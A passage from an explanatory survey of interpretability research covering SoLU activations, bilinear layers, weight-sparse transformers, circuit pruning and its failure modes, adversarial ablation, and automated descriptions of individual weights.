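A milder restriction changes only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage networks from spreading a feature over several neurons. They multiplied each neuron's input by its softmax share of the layer:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

If four neurons receive 4, 0, 0 and 0, they output values close to 4, 0, 0 and 0. If they receive 1, 1, 1 and 1, each outputs 1/4. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread evenly over many neurons becomes much weaker.

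On its own, this made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, removed almost all of this loss in performance. The largest model had about 50 billion parameters, far more than any other network in this section.

To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each one and counted it as readable if one idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the change raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 they rated from each version.

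The normalisation step probably also lets hidden features through. The activation function shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but normalisation can enlarge it again when nothing stronger is present. The researchers inspected the activations before normalisation, when such a feature looks negligible. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated examples among the weak activations after normalisation. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the performance results, because the performance loss disappeared once spread-out features could pass through.

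Elhage and colleagues still considered the change an improvement, because they could understand many neurons that they couldn't before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, since a neuron that has one clear meaning when strongly active can have several when weakly active. This is also a problem for Cammarata's more recent argument for interpreting neurons.

### Bilinear layers

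Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which analysts can partly understand from their weights, without running any data. A ReLU is hard to analyse this way because whether it is on depends on the input. Each unit in a bilinear layer instead computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, so each output of the layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with a fixed weight for each pair.

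These weights form a table called an interaction matrix. A standard calculation, eigendecomposition, rewrites it as a list of patterns, each with a number for its importance. The output is the sum, over all patterns, of the importance times the square of how well the input matches the pattern. For example, the product of two inputs can be rewritten as

*x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)².

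One pattern here detects inputs that agree and the other detects inputs that differ, and they count in opposite directions.

In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of patterns for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The main patterns for 5 looked like its top stroke and its lower part. The weights also revealed overfitting in some networks, where the patterns were concentrated on stray pixels at the edges.

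The researchers also tried a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier work on the challenge had needed several methods and the original data. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one pattern dominated and computed the required similarity. The network squares the match with this pattern, so the picture and its negative both count.

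Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard ones for the same training time, and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. But the largest model they analysed was a small language model, where they found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after "not". They found it using features from sparse autoencoders trained on activations, so this analysis did depend on data.

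Depth is another obstacle. The output of one bilinear layer depends on products of two inputs, but two layers in a row can involve products of four, and three can involve products of eight. Attention adds a softmax, which doesn't reduce to such products. Another way to limit the number of interactions is to train most of a network's weights to be zero, which removes connections.

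## Training language models with mostly zero weights

A compiled network is readable largely because each of its parts connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave language models the same property by training them with nearly all their weights set to exactly zero. They could then trace a few simple behaviours down to individual weights. In February 2026, a replication showed that their method for extracting circuits can also find circuits that misdescribe the model.

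### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have the general design of GPT-2 and were trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They usually kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left nonzero. Training still calculated an update for every weight, so a weight that had been set to zero could become nonzero again.

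In a sparse network, each extra neuron used to represent a feature takes up some of a limited number of connections. This favors concentrating each feature in fewer neurons, whereas spreading it over dozens has no such penalty in an ordinary network. When the researchers widened the models without adding nonzero weights, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

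### Pruning to the smallest circuit

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string.

The circuits for these tasks have much smaller parts than the indirect object circuit, where a node was a whole attention head with nearly 200,000 weights. Here a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

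To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues trained a mask with one number for each node. The search keeps a node if its number is positive and otherwise freezes its activation at its average over the training data. It adjusts the numbers to lower a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. Keeping or deleting a node is an all-or-nothing choice, so the search uses a smooth approximation of it. The result is the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune its settings. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to improve the fit, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

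They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Deleting just the sparse model's circuit for a task severely damaged its performance on that task.

Activation patching would have given better scores but less complete circuits, because it detects only what differs between paired prompts. In the `.add` task, it would have missed the parts that carry the variable's name, which is the same in both prompts.

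### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the test prompts, the opening quote shares a token with a round bracket, either `("` or `('`.

The first MLP layer has one neuron for each kind of quote. The layer uses them to write two signals into the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call a quote detector and a quote type classifier. In idealised form, with sizes ignored, the signals are:

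| Token | Quote detector | Quote type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to attend to the opening quote rather than the words in between. It copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value raises the logit of `")` and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

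OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and only nine of them belong to the circuit. The explanation covers what these parts do when a string closes, and the other 32 edges presumably matter for other text. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text.

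The account also treats the head's query, which controls what the final token looks for, as a constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at one value on all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant captures most but not all of what the query does.

### Counting brackets

A second task asks whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`, which depends on whether it is nested inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

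1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to the residual stream.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold and favours `]]` only if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of other tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The circuit should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The unpruned model did make this error, and its errors closely followed the decline in the averaged signal. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite error.

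These predictions are good evidence for the account because they concern the full model on inputs not used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may be averaging too, although other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

The three steps simplify what the search found. The researchers removed some later parts that seemed to repeat earlier work, and scaled up two activations to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition. In one case, they checked whether the later part was redundant by replacing its output with a multiple of the earlier part's. This raised the loss on all text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the output, so the later part was mostly redundant. The six channels in the account have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217 edges.

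The researchers interpreted three circuits this way, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took roughly a researcher-day, compared with months for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers are less sure of this account than of the other two.

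### The price of sparsity

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the Nvidia H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that can skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so developers are unlikely to build frontier models this way.

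The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for the more complex tasks still contained nodes with several functions. The researchers hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in case the same circuit patterns recur in larger dense models. Even if that works, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be enormous, and people may need automated tools to understand them.

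### From sparse models to dense ones

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's activations at one layer into the sparse model's and back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

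The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. When they edited the quote type channel so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make `return True` look like `while True`, raised the probability of a colon less steeply. These preliminary results show that a channel corresponds to a direction that can steer the dense model. As with the misleading direction in GPT-2 small, this does not establish that the dense model normally uses the direction, or that it runs the same algorithm as the sparse model.

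Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested more directly whether dense and sparse models share circuits. They trained transformers at several levels of sparsity to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. The circuits in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to contain very similar sets of attention heads, but the overlap between their groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. Even the similarity in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

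Deleting most of a model's weights after training doesn't seem to make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers became larger on average after such pruning.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, rather than deleting weights directly. They treat each connection point between the two matrices as a unit that can belong to a circuit. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then trained the remaining values further. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, and used less than 1% as much data.

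In the model trained from the start, deleting the circuits for two of the four tasks, including indirect object identification, barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the behaviour. However, about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, so it is a poor guide to models in which only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. It may also have performed those tasks poorly before the deletion.

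### A circuit for a nonsense task

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The February 2026 replication, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, showed that this problem can be serious. It tested small models trained on children's stories on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified indirect object task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

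The main result largely held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further experiments suggested that they could misrepresent the models they came from.

In the first test, the researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would learn this from stories, but the pruning search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the nonsense answer. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the search finds real behaviour more easily. But a low loss and a small circuit are not enough to show that a model contains the mechanism.

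The second experiment compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token, so the step that finds the name is missing. The circuit still gives the right answer because the search kept only channels that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, and averaging them over all tokens picks up little besides the name.

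Pruning could also change a node's role. One node was active on men's names in the full model, but in the pruned model it responded to women's names, with the opposite sign. Another appeared to detect questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. An analyst who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have misdescribed what they do in the full model.

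### The wrong rule for pronouns

The most informative experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. Two rules therefore gave the right answer: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the one that doesn't match the second. If both names are female, the first rule correctly gives "her", but the second gives "him".

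The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits assigned a probability near zero to the right answer on same-gender sentences, which suggests that they followed the second rule.

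The model might contain both rules, with the first usually determining the output, in which case these circuits would be real parts of the model but a badly incomplete account of it. Either way, anyone using one of them to predict the model's behaviour would be wrong about most same-gender sentences. A different random starting point could also have led the same analyst to the opposite conclusion.

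### How layer normalisation helps a circuit cheat

Part of the explanation is that layer normalisation rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 in the full model, and the part of it that favours the right answer has a length of 1. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 shrinks that part to 0.1. Suppose pruning then removes most of the nodes, so the stream's length falls to 0.5 and the useful part falls to 0.2. After rescaling, the useful part is 0.4, so its effect on the logits is four times as large as in the full model, even though it was only a fifth as large before rescaling.

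The researcher prevented this by fixing the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, and the circuits became much larger. The circuits in the larger of two models also did better on same-gender sentences, but those in the smaller model did worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The replication set deleted nodes to zero when finding circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The replication used zeros because they usually produced smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. This concern may apply less to Gao and colleagues' best-tested circuits, because they used averages and their successful predictions about long lists were for the full model.

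The author also stresses that the evidence counts against the pruning method, not sparse training. It is an open question whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under stricter pruning, and the author proposes testing this next.

### Random and adversarial ablation

In a discussion of the replication, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained why pruning so easily gives misleading results. A large network has a huge number of combinations of nodes that could be deleted, and in some of these combinations, each node matters individually but their effects cancel out. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit add 5 and −5 to the logit of the right answer. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary ablation makes them look irrelevant, even though deleting only one would change the logit by 5.

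The proposed remedy is to delete the nodes outside a circuit in many different combinations, including partial deletions. The combinations can be random or chosen to do as much damage as possible. If the nodes outside the circuit don't matter, no combination should change the answer much.

Parameter decomposition uses this idea to divide a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training requires that removing the other pieces, fully or partly, in random and adversarial combinations, leaves the output about the same. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205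 matter for an average token.

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the pieces behind particular predictions, with and without the stricter test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Ordinary pruning found six pieces that raised this to 90%. They form two easily understood paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting that a pronoun is likely to follow "lost". But when an adversary chose how to remove the remaining pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. Pruning with random removal led to a circuit of 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

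| Prediction | Ordinary pruning | Random and adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 6 pieces | 160 pieces |
| A closing angle bracket after `< u , v` | 14 pieces | 158 pieces |

The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out pieces that normally keep the model from predicting other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on finding circuits, since most of it uses ordinary ablation. The concern is plausible for any circuit chosen for a high score, including those found automatically for GPT-2 small.

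The stricter circuits are also harder to read, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces. The larger circuit is still incomplete, because under adversarial removal the probability of "her" was only 44%, compared with 59% in the full model.

It isn't obvious how strong the adversary should be. With enough freedom, it can break even a faithful circuit by combining small random effects that never add up in normal use. The commenter therefore suggested making the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of examples, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition held up reasonably well against an adversary that had 20 steps to refine its choices, but collapsed against one that had 160. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, so the analyst has to decide how much robustness is enough.

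### Describing one weight at a time

Sparse models also let researchers study what each weight does across all the training text, without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and show those passages to a language model. The language model writes short Python functions to predict where the weight matters, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. The best of 100 attempts becomes the weight's description.

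To test a description of where a weight matters, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except in the described places, then remove it only in those places. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only in the described places limits the rise to 1 unit, those places account for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places leaves a rise of 8 units, the other places account for 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 80% (100% minus 20%), which is 80%. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

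| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12–31%, but the last column reports the most demanding test and shows the clearest difference between sparse and dense models. Since this method involves no pruning, the result is evidence for sparse training that doesn't depend on the disputed circuits. Still, most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed. Weights with a large effect on the loss did better, with about a quarter passing reliably.

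The descriptions can reveal detail that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the replication's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech when judged only by what activates it. Some of its input weights do raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", but others lower it on similar verbs, such as "thought" and "believed", which keeps the neuron from responding to them.

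Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a weight from the string-closing circuit. When a description could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When descriptions could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the best one scored 0.83. Longer strings would need a description that tracks whether a string is still open, and none of the functions the language model wrote did this.

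These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes then. The pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions. Stronger models wrote more descriptions that passed, so some of the weights that failed may only need a better description.
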